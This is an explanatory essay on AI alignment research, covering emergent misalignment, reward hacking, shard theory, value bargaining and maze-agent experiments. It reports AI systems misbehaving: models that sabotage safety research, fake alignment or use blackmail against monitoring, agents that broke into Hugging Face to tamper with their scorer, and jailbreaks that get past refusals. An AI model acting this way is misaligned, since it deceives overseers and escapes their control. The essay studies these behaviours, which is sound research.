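Experiments on *emergent misalignment* give the most direct evidence of which concepts training ties behaviour to. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

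The effect extends beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it with incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

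Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. They trained it on the kind of text GPT-4o saw in pretraining, then identified the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to speech by morally dubious characters. Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in some of the reasoning models' chains of thought.

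Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. A villain is more likely than a conscientious assistant to hand over flawed code without warning, so strengthening the villain persona makes the training examples more probable. It also makes the villain's other behaviour more probable.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this account on four openly available models. Training on subtly harmful advice made 17–35% of the models' answers to a standard set of questions misaligned. When they instead amplified one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in a model trained on good advice, 62% of its answers were misaligned. Only about a fifth of the features they selected had this effect, but almost none of the randomly chosen features did. A search of a million web documents linked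 the effective features to stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity *before* narrow training can predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards, which also suggests that the training draws on something already in the model.

But villain stories alone don't seem to make a model act like a villain. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the documents they had found, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did have an effect. Apparently, either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text helps attach the concept to the model's own behaviour.

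The size of the effect varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on a general alignment test. It also cites an earlier study that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, reports lower alignment scores in all four models it tested, including two much larger Qwen models.

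### Why broad concepts cut both ways

Betley's model could have fitted its training examples by learning only to put security flaws in Python code, but the training also strengthened a broad concept the model already had. This is encouraging for Wentworth's second step, which requires a learner to fit limited data by using an existing concept. If a few thousand examples of bad code can bring out a villainous character, a similar number of examples of good behaviour might bring out a decent one that also behaves well in situations the examples don't cover.

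Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. However, the model had been a well-behaved assistant before the experiment, and restoring an established persona may be much easier than creating one.

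The same results suggest that it is hard to control which concept a model learns. Most people reading Betley's examples would have said that they taught a model to write flawed code, but the training taught it much more. People share the concept of a villain and can recognize it in the model's behavior, but this didn't help anyone predict that training would select it. Systematic rating errors could have a similar effect. A model that earns approval for six flattering falsehoods might learn to flatter people in those six situations, or it might become the kind of character who lies whenever lying is useful. We can't tell from the dataset which to expect.

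The control with educational requests suggests that the apparent reason for an action can matter as much as the action. The model wrote insecure code in both cases, but only the version without an educational request implied bad intentions. This fits Turner's view that developers have to influence which computations are active when training reinforces a behaviour. The apparent reason for an action is one practical thing they can change.

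But these characters all come from human writing. An AI that learned mainly from its own discoveries might fit its training examples using concepts people wouldn't recognize.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found that the usual remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned.

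The effects were larger with code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time after training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard tests but still become misaligned when a prompt contained cues from the coding data.

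The reassuring result with educational requests did not fully hold for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. After training on those requests, it behaved well except when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. This is a reason to be cautious about Wang and colleagues' success with 120 examples, since a model may seem to have recovered only because the test contains no cues from the earlier training.

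These findings fit shard theory's claim that training produces influences active only in certain contexts. They also make it harder to tell whether a value will transfer, because developers may test an AI only in contexts that activate the intended value, and a more capable AI may enter contexts that activate something else.

### When cheating spreads

The villain experiments deliberately rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour, but developers can also reward it by accident, for example when a model cheats to pass its tests, which is known as reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*,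 and it resembles the educational framing in Betley's experiment.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had it solve 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that cheating was rewarded. They then combined ten measures into an overall misalignment score, including whether the model would frame a colleague to gain influence and whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Five runs that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation also learned to cheat, but they scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

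Jose and Stastny next tried to give the model the same outlook before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its opinion in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so every run was more misaligned than any run without the documents.

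Some of the extra misalignment was present before the reinforcement learning, though mainly on the blackmail test. Documents that instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny concluded that this kind of training can add a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

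The finding matters for checking what training has tied a goal to, because asking the model about its beliefs would have led the researchers to expect the wrong result. A model can sincerely, or at least consistently, describe cheating as harmless while further training still connects cheating to a harmful persona.

Cheating doesn't always spread this far. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, though it deceived people and undermined oversight more often. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new ways to do it, but didn't become worse in character. Anthropic's experiment also used synthetic documents, which may explain part of the difference. Another team trying to replicate Anthropic's work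 saw no benefit from inoculation prompting.

Whether the cheating spreads makes little difference to the proxy window. In all these experiments, the models learned to exploit the gap between passing tests and writing working software, much as the rater-model exploits flattery.

### Agents that studied their scorer

A more capable system provided a case outside a designed experiment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same title that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning,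 their most common motive was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

Wentworth's window requires a learner that can't work out how its ratings are produced. These agents tried hard to find out, though some of their beliefs about the scorer were wrong. Their behaviour suggests that the window will be hard to maintain for capable agents, at least when they can investigate how people judge them. A developer can add noise to ratings, but the agent may learn about the rating process from other sources.

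It is less clear what the agents ultimately wanted. An agent might want a high score for its own sake, or it might want to finish the task and treat the scorer as an obstacle. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, even when they tried to disguise their cheating. The investigation relied mainly on transcripts from one week, and one unreleased model produced most of the activity. So the incident is strong evidence that these agents attended to the measure of success instead of the intended task, but it doesn't establish that they valued reward in Turner's sense.

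### The argument from jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay from February 2026, treats jailbreaks as a test of whether training ties a model's goals to simple moral concepts, such as the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm. If alignment came easily, this rule should be among the first that models reliably follow, because training data discusses it often, raters don't reward recipes for nerve agents, and AI companies have strong reasons to enforce it.

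But people kept finding new jailbreaks, often within days of a model's release. Some change only the wording or format of a request, not its meaning. The essay concludes that the models understand the rule but have learned narrower proxies for it, so the models refuse only when a request resembles the training examples.

The essay is partly a response to more optimistic writers. *Alignment will happen by default*, for example, describes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as so strongly aligned that it resists attempts to make it harmful. The response applies less to Wentworth's post, because he expected alignment by default to fail about nine times out of ten.

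Several readers thought the essay's conclusion was too strong. One replied that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, and asked how perfect it needs to be. Another argued that a language model can simulate many characters, so the model as a whole can't meaningfully be called aligned or misaligned. On this view, many jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with a different character without changing the assistant's values. The author replied that the safety of the whole system is what matters. Alignment by default would have to make the assistant good and also keep it in control when someone tries to replace it.

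A third reply was that being fooled is different from having bad values. A decent person may do harm because someone has lied to them. Some jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping would be right. One commenter took their success as a sign that the model has absorbed moral reasoning, since otherwise the lie would not sway it. Another reader objected that many jailbreaks contain no such story, and some are strings of apparent nonsense.

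Some jailbreaks are therefore stronger evidence against alignment by default than others, depending on how they work. If a model believes an implausible story, the problem is gullibility, which greater capability might fix. Nonsense strings that break a model usually come from a long automated search, and an AI working on ordinary tasks may never encounter anything like them. The strongest evidence comes from requests that the model understands in two forms but refuses in only one. In these cases, something other than the harm controls the refusal, just as something other than diamond could control what the robot gathers.

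The essay adds that if companies eventually stopped jailbreaks, this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy. Years of finding and fixing failures could make refusals reliable even if no single round of training had tied them to the right concept.

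## Do contextual values bargain or collapse under reflection?

Even if training ties one of an AI's values to the right concept, the AI will have other values too. Turner expects the robot in his diamond plan to also like power, winning games and, slightly, human approval, with each value active only in some situations. A capable AI will eventually notice that these values conflict. The intended value transfers only if it still has some influence after the AI has dealt with those conflicts.

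### The values handshake

Turner calls the settlement he expects a *values handshake*. By the time the robot in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* can reflect, even its liking for diamonds has several parts. One part favours acquiring diamonds and is active in most situations. Another favours looking at diamonds and is active only when some are nearby. Suppose the robot has a brief chance to acquire 100 distant diamonds while a few others lie close by. The nearby diamonds activate the second part, so the robot goes to look at them and misses the 100. Acquiring the 100 first would have served both parts better, because the robot could still have looked at the others afterwards. An agent that can modify itself has good reason to stop making such mistakes. Turner expects it to continue until it has replaced its collection of triggers with a single utility function that applies in every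 situation.

Turner argues that this function will include diamonds because the agent chooses a utility function as it chooses anything else, by predicting the results and judging them by its current values. If its decisions depend mainly on diamonds, it would reject a function that it predicts will lead to none. He thinks the same reasoning rules out bizarre settlements between values. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds wouldn't adopt a rule that fills the universe with tiny dog-like and diamond-like squiggles if they could foresee that result.

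The argument is valid, but it assumes that diamonds dominate the agent's decisions when it settles on its function. The handshake includes only the values that are active at that moment. Turner warns of an "internal coup", in which a few values suddenly lead the agent to modify itself in their favour.

One commenter raised other ways the settlement could go wrong. Shards may not be capable enough to predict where a function leads, and competition with other AIs might force the agent to settle before it is ready. The commenter also pointed out that a function that suits the AI's mix of values may not suit people, whose mix is different, and this problem remains even if the handshake works perfectly.

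### Soares's objections and Turner's replies

Soares thinks Turner's plan would fail well before the robot's values could reach any bargain. If developers reward a robot only for reaching diamonds, he argued, it will steer towards diamonds without ever learning to think. Turner replied that his plan already includes chess and difficult mazes, and that developers can put a diamond at the end of any task that takes skill. He also suggested how reinforcement could make a network more capable than the people it first imitated. Human experts are often good at noticing what matters, such as a patient's weight, but bad at combining it with other facts, so simple formulas can outperform them. Reinforcement might similarly find better ways to combine the skills a network had copied from people.

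Soares had anticipated harder tasks, and he expects them to reinforce other drives, such as a drive to understand the world or to use memory efficiently. Turner agreed that the robot would acquire values unrelated to diamonds, but he expects the diamond value to grow the most because every task ends with a diamond. However, a drive to understand the world would also help with nearly every task, so the same reasoning predicts that it would grow too. In Turner's own story, power-seeking grows in the same way, becoming a value in its own right because it is useful so often.

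Readers argued about whether such side effects had displaced the original aim in people. One pointed out that humans are curious and still have children. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they are satisfying other desires, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. The first reader replied that this is far from the near-total failure MIRI predicts for AI. So far, these side effects have weakened the original aim in people but not eliminated it.

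Soares also expects the robot to learn the wrong concepts. It might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner accepted that the diamond shard might not form properly, but asked why these values should replace it rather than exist alongside it. With a few extra values, the robot would end up with fewer diamonds if its values bargain, but possibly with none if they collapse into one.

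Soares's most serious objection is that Turner's plan gives no argument that reflection would end with the robot making diamonds. His first example is that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by caring about distant people as much as about those in front of them, or by caring about nearby people as little as they now care about distant ones. His other example is a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person might side with the unease even though the enjoyment is much stronger.

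Turner pointed to his argument that an agent that bases its decisions on diamonds won't choose a future without them. He also thought a value's strength is some evidence that it will last, since people usually endorse what they often enjoy. In his view, the love of mockery is at risk because it directly opposes other values, such as kindness, that are more active when the person reflects. Diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, so an agent that valued both could trade between them, using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

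This explains why a liking for diamonds may be safer than a liking for mockery, but it doesn't deal with the example of the bomb, where the person has to decide how widely a single value applies. The robot would face a similar decision, because it learned to value diamonds that it could walk to. It might extend that value to diamonds in other galaxies or conclude that only nearby ones matter. Both utility functions would include diamonds, but they would lead to very different futures.

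Work in philosophy supports Soares's claim that the details of reflection matter. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) models this process on a computer. It argues that people who start with the same views can each reach a stable position and still disagree, depending on how they bring principles and cases into line. If AI systems reflect in a similar way, developers would have to know both an AI's values and how it revises them to predict the result.

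Soares also objected that the plan might not teach researchers how to aim a mind at a target, which was MIRI's purpose in posing the diamond problem. MIRI's challenge was to build an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, and an AI that makes some diamonds while spending most of its resources on other things wouldn't show that anyone knew how to do that. Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve MIRI's version of the problem. He compared his plan to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is useful even to someone who can't say how the finished network will work.

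Soares predicts that the AI's scattered values would be best satisfied by a universe filled with something other than diamond. Turner asks why the diamond shard wouldn't count against that outcome. But his reply assumes that the AI has a strong diamond shard, and Soares doubts that it would have a real one at all.

### From habits to planners

To take part in a handshake, a shard has to respond to the predicted results of adopting a new utility function. But Pope and Turner originally estimated that most shards are "optimizers" only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium is. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page suggests that shards in large networks can become sophisticated enough to negotiate. It adds that this negotiation might explain why people act against their own better judgement and why moral reflection changes what they value.

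A reader of Turner's plan complained that the theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with several rational planners making a deal, without explaining how one becomes the other. How a collection of habits becomes a rational agent was already a mystery, and the reader thought shard theory reproduced it inside the agent's head. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, similarly thought shard theorists were so determined to reject the picture of a single rational maximizer that they had neglected how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner agreed with the reader that the gap was substantial and said he was trying to write out how a reflective agent made of shards would plan.

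The gap matters because values that can't drive planning may have little influence on the outcome of the bargaining. One commenter expected the final utility function to depend mostly on the one or few values most closely tied to the agent's reflective thinking. A person who wants ice cream whenever they see it usually treats the urge as a fact about themselves and plans around it, rather than concluding that eating ice cream is a moral good. The commenter suspected that many of an AI's safety-related habits would be like this urge, while drives towards science or power would be part of the planning from the start.

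Another commenter was more optimistic and suggested treating reflection as another training context. Developers could have the robot think about its own values and reward it when it concluded that it wanted more diamonds. This would help if the reward strengthened the value itself, but the robot might instead learn only to state the conclusion that earns the reward.

Charlie Steiner, in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), called such unsolved steps "magic" to remind researchers that they don't know how to do them. One is timing the reflection. An AI that reflects too early could lock in the simple goals of its first tasks, and one that reflects too late might already have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Another is choosing the tasks. Very simple ones may teach habits that have nothing to do with people, while very hard ones may teach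 poor substitutes for the intended skill. In Steiner's example, a beginner plays chess only against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and gets a reward for each captured piece. The beginner would learn to trade pieces but not to win.

Turner wasn't convinced that good choices lie in a narrow range with bad ones on either side. He thought it plausible that values form so robustly that the obvious approaches will work. Steiner asked how anyone could find this out in advance. Turner answered that the claim could be true without anyone being justified in believing it, and agreed that researchers would need more information to be confident. This is a large concession because developers have to decide whether to let an AI start modifying itself.

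A supporter of shard theory objected to the idea of locking in values, since people reflect and still change their moral views. Steiner replied that he meant something more limited, like avoiding heroin because you know what it would do to your desires. He also said he would be surprised if current experiments could predict when an agent will start protecting its goals in this way.

### Value systematization

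Ngo's own account of reflection, *Value systematization* (2023), describes a different way for an agent to become consistent. In *value systematization*, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo compares this to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against what he calls conservatism, the preservation of its existing values and goals. This might happen as training gradually builds the agent's reasoning about conflicts into its weights, or the agent might deliberately look for a simpler value.

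After a successful handshake, the robot still values diamonds, and its other values affect only how many it makes. After systematization, it might value diamonds only as one kind of rare material, and switch to another that was easier to produce. Ngo's example is someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian (someone who cares mainly about maximizing welfare), decides that honesty is only a means to that end, and from then on lies whenever it is useful. In shard theory's terms, the other shards have formed a coalition that leaves honesty with almost no power. This is why Ngo distrusts arguments that use shards to show that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

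Ngo imagines an AI that likes forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, and comes to value influence over people in general. Another AI might combine curiosity with a liking for new tools and stockpiled resources and end up valuing power. Systematization can also help, since an AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo worries that developers would find it hard to predict or detect which of these was happening, especially if a new situation triggered it. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

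People provide examples of both processes. Some extend their concern for family and friends to much larger groups, and some become utilitarians. Many Westerners judge actions mainly by the harm done, and are less likely than others to condemn eating a dead person who had consented to it. But Ngo notes that people seldom try to systematize their taste in food, so morality may be a special case. Commenters added that systematizing may be mostly a habit of educated Westerners, who might have learned it from science. One commenter also doubted that self-described utilitarians have really changed their values, and thought that many have a somewhat confused verbal side that conflicts with the rest of their mind and sometimes suppresses it.

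One shard theorist described moral philosophy as a negotiation. Suppose someone has firm rules against stealing and killing, but these don't help them choose between charities. They try utilitarianism and look for cases where it conflicts with their older values. They can then amend the new theory, use it only for choosing charities, or reject it. Someone who uses utilitarian calculations to decide where to donate, but would never use them to decide whether to betray a friend, seems to have reached this kind of bargain.

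In the comments on Ngo's essay, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis asked why an agent would ever systematize its values. If it cares about three things and discovers a simpler value that covers all three, it still cares about the three things. It might use the simpler value as a shortcut, but it would have no reason to replace them with it. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy because this helps them both, but it would still care about the economy only as a means to that end. Ruthenis thought people drift towards their broader values because they forget that these are only means, and that an ideal agent wouldn't forget.

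Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to keep unchanged. Someone with several moral rules may have no way to settle conflicts between them, and may not even know what counts as a lie. A broader value can settle such questions, but it may change what the old rules mean, much as Darwin's theory changed what biologists meant by saying that an organism fits its environment. Ruthenis replied that people do choose when their rules conflict, usually by working out which matters more to them. He added that an agent that wants a gear to turn once a minute wouldn't change that goal after learning what the whole machine is for.

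Ruthenis seems right about goals as precise as the gear's, and Ngo seems right about vaguer ones. Most trained values are probably vague, like the robot's concept "clear hard stone", which doesn't settle whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts. Natural abstractions may therefore matter during reflection too, because an agent has less reason to replace a value with a broader one if the value is tied to a concept that stays clear as the agent learns.

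Ngo also gives reasons to expect less systematization in AIs than in people. Artificial networks can be larger and learn from more data than brains, so they have less need for simple values. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts an agent already has, so "human flourishing" may not be much more complicated than "power" for an AI. But he describes an opposite process, *concretization*, that also removes values. If an AI values resources in general but is later trained only where money is available, it may end up valuing money alone. An AI that has merged most of its values might also drop a remaining value because keeping it adds so much complexity. Ngo says all of this is very speculative.

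### Dividing one unit of resource

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule an agent uses to combine its values. The agent has one unit of material and values both staples and diamonds, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It turns a share $x$ into staples and the rest into diamonds, and each value's payoff is the share it receives. If the agent maximizes the weighted sum of the payoffs, it maximizes

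$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.$$

This is largest at $x=1$, so the agent makes no diamonds, although they had 40% of the weight.

Weighted Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the payoffs instead, with the weights as exponents:

$$x^{0.6}(1-x)^{0.4}.$$

The product is zero if either value gets nothing. It is largest where $0.6/x = 0.4/(1-x)$, which gives $x=0.6$, so diamonds receive 0.4 of the material.

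The result also depends on whether each extra unit of a value's share adds as much payoff as the one before. In the table below, "constant" means a value's payoff equals its share, and "diminishing" means the payoff equals the square root of the share.

| Returns from staples | Returns from diamonds | Diamonds' share, weighted sum | Diamonds' share, Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0 | 0.40 |
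| Diminishing | Diminishing | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Constant | Diminishing | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Diminishing | Constant | 0.44 | 0.57 |

If either value has diminishing returns, maximizing the weighted sum still yields some diamonds. But if only diamonds have diminishing returns, their share under Nash bargaining falls from 0.40 to 0.25, because a small share already satisfies that value fairly well and leaves less to gain from a larger one.

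Differences between materials can also help the weaker value. Suppose both values have constant returns, but a second unit of material makes twice as many diamonds as the first unit would. Turning the second unit into diamonds adds $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ to the weighted sum, while turning it into staples adds 0.6, so the agent makes staples from the first unit and diamonds from the second. This is Turner's trade between comets, and it works even for an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, as long as some materials are more than 1.5 times as good for diamonds.

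Under either rule, a value that is dormant when the agent makes the settlement has zero weight and gets nothing. If the diamond value is only weakly active, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.6 for staples, Nash bargaining gives it a share of $0.1/0.7$, or about 0.14.

A shard's ability to plan can matter as much as its weight. Nash bargaining normally divides only what a deal adds to what each side would have without one. Suppose the staple shard is so closely tied to the agent's planning that, without a deal, half the material would go to staples and the other half would be wasted. The deal then divides only the second half. With the original weights, staples end up with $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ of the material and diamonds with 0.2.

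Nobody knows which rule, if either, a trained network would follow. The bidding in shard theory looks more like a weighted sum. Under that rule, the diamond shard in the example bids against making only staples and loses. Turner's argument avoids this problem because he assumes the agent bases its decisions mainly on diamonds. It gives much less reason to expect human values to survive if each has only a small share of the influence and several unwanted drives compete with them.

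### Whether coherence requires a weighted sum

According to coherence arguments, agents with inconsistent preferences can be led to give something up for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers diamonds to staples, staples to sapphires, and sapphires to diamonds, and will pay a little to trade each for the one it prefers. After three trades, it has the item it started with and less money. Agents that avoid such losses and meet some conditions on how they choose between gambles act as if they maximize the expected value of a utility function. Experiments can test how closely the choices of current models fit this description.

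The commenter who questioned Turner about the handshake thought that an agent made of shards would most likely end up with an explicit utility function. Turner accepted that many such agents would, but considered this a fairly mild claim. He sees a utility function as a yardstick that an agent makes for its own use and can design to preserve what it cares about.

The example with staples and diamonds supports him. The agent could make every decision by maximizing the expected value of

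$$0.6\log x + 0.4\log(1-x),$$

which is the logarithm of the Nash product. No series of trades could lead it in a circle, and it would still use 0.4 of the material for diamonds. Coherence in this sense therefore doesn't require the agent to give everything to staples.

A stronger argument comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group and each of its members follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles, and the group goes along with its members whenever they all agree, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. If the members are an agent's values, the agent with the logarithmic function sometimes fails to go along with them even when they all agree.

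For example, suppose the agent can either divide one unit, with 0.6 going to staples and 0.4 to diamonds, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of turning 1.1 units into staples and a 40% chance of turning them into diamonds. The gamble yields an average of 0.66 for staples and 0.44 for diamonds, so with constant returns both values do better under it. The agent still refuses, because each outcome leaves one value with nothing and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It rejects a plan that is better by all of its values, which is the kind of mistake the handshake was supposed to remove.

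The agent could avoid this by applying the Nash product to the average payoffs instead of the final ones. It would then accept the gamble. But if the gamble came out in favour of staples, the agent would want to divide the material again, so it would need some way to hold itself to the result.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't fix the weights, so they need not match the influence each value had before the settlement. With equal weights and constant returns, every way of dividing the unit gives the same total, so the agent could keep its bargain of 0.6 to 0.4 without breaking any of the theorem's conditions. But if the same material yielded 1% more staples, the equally weighted sum would be highest with all of it turned into staples.

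The theorem also assumes that each value has consistent preferences about gambles. A habit that only makes the robot walk towards visible diamonds has no such preferences, so the theorem applies only after shards have become something like planners. Shard theory has yet to explain how that happens.

Turner's plan does include training on gambles, which in effect gives the robot's diamond value constant returns. If the robot's other main value also had constant returns and the settlement between them were a weighted sum, the robot would use all of the material in the example for diamonds if they had 51% of the weight, and none if they had 49%.

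## What experiments show about the values of trained models

Values can bargain only if a network has more than one, so Turner's group looked for several in a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The mouse starts at the bottom left and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to that corner earned the same reward.

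### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what the network did once the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

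Whether the mouse went for the cheese depended most on how far the cheese was from the corner. The team's forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it doesn't make even a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theorists would expect this, because a shard should be most active in situations like those that formed it.

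Turner had also predicted that the straight-line distance would matter. An agent that only wanted its reward quickly would go by the number of steps to the cheese, since it can't walk through walls. But if seeing nearby cheese activates a cheese shard, cheese just behind a wall should still attract the mouse. In a more careful analysis, Peli Grietzer found strong evidence that the other two distances mattered but only weak evidence for straight-line distance. Its effect appeared fairly consistently, though, in more than a dozen similar networks trained with the cheese placed in regions of other sizes.

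The researchers then looked inside the network and found that, of the 128 grids of numbers (called channels) it computes about halfway through, eleven visibly track the cheese. To test these, they replaced the eleven channels' values with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though squares far from its usual route to the corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

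In another experiment, the team recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activity, then subtracted that change from the activity as the mouse moved. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. A similar edit strengthened the pull of the corner, and the two edits didn't disrupt each other when combined. This suggests that the pulls of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate.

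One commenter objected that the channels might encode the network's belief about where the cheese is, rather than any motivation to get it. Turner replied that a motivation is made of parts that aren't motivations, and that a circuit which draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is should be called a motivation. The objection is fair for the edits, since subtracting the cheese signal often made the mouse act as if no cheese were there, but it doesn't affect the behavioural evidence that the mouse is drawn to both places.

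Shard theory predicted that the network would have several goals that depend on context. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument predicts that training can install an unintended goal, such as reaching the corner, and is consistent with the other results. The experiment favours Turner on one point he disputed with Soares, because the unintended goal existed alongside the intended one instead of replacing it. It also gives some support to Wentworth's idea of redirecting an agent by editing its goal, although this network stores the cheese's location in many places.

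The system, however, had only 3.5 million weights, and even a small modern language model has about two thousand times as many. It also had no memory and no way to think about its own goals, so it couldn't have negotiated a values handshake or protected a value from training. One critic expected newer algorithms, which plan with a learned model of the world, to produce agents much closer to single-minded reward maximizers.

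### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

For language models, the best-known evidence points towards unity. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They put each pair to the models in both orders, then fitted a statistical model in which every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. How often a language model should choose $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, measured against their spreads:

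$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The normal distribution converts $d$ into a probability, which is 50% when $d$ is zero and approaches 100% as $d$ grows. If diamonds had an average utility of 1 and staples 0, each with a spread of 1, a language model would be expected to choose diamonds about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer the model comes to having a single scale of value.

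The fit improved as models became larger and more capable, and circular preferences, the kind that coherence arguments warn about, became rarer. Choosing by coin flip would make a quarter of triples circular, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also read the utilities more accurately from the internal activity of larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

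Researchers who expect capable agents to act as if they had one utility function predicted this trend. It is also compatible with shard theory, since an agent that adds up several values with fixed weights has a single consistent ranking too. The test can't be used to distinguish one value from a stable mixture of many. Its questions also all take much the same form, so it would miss values that become active only in other situations.

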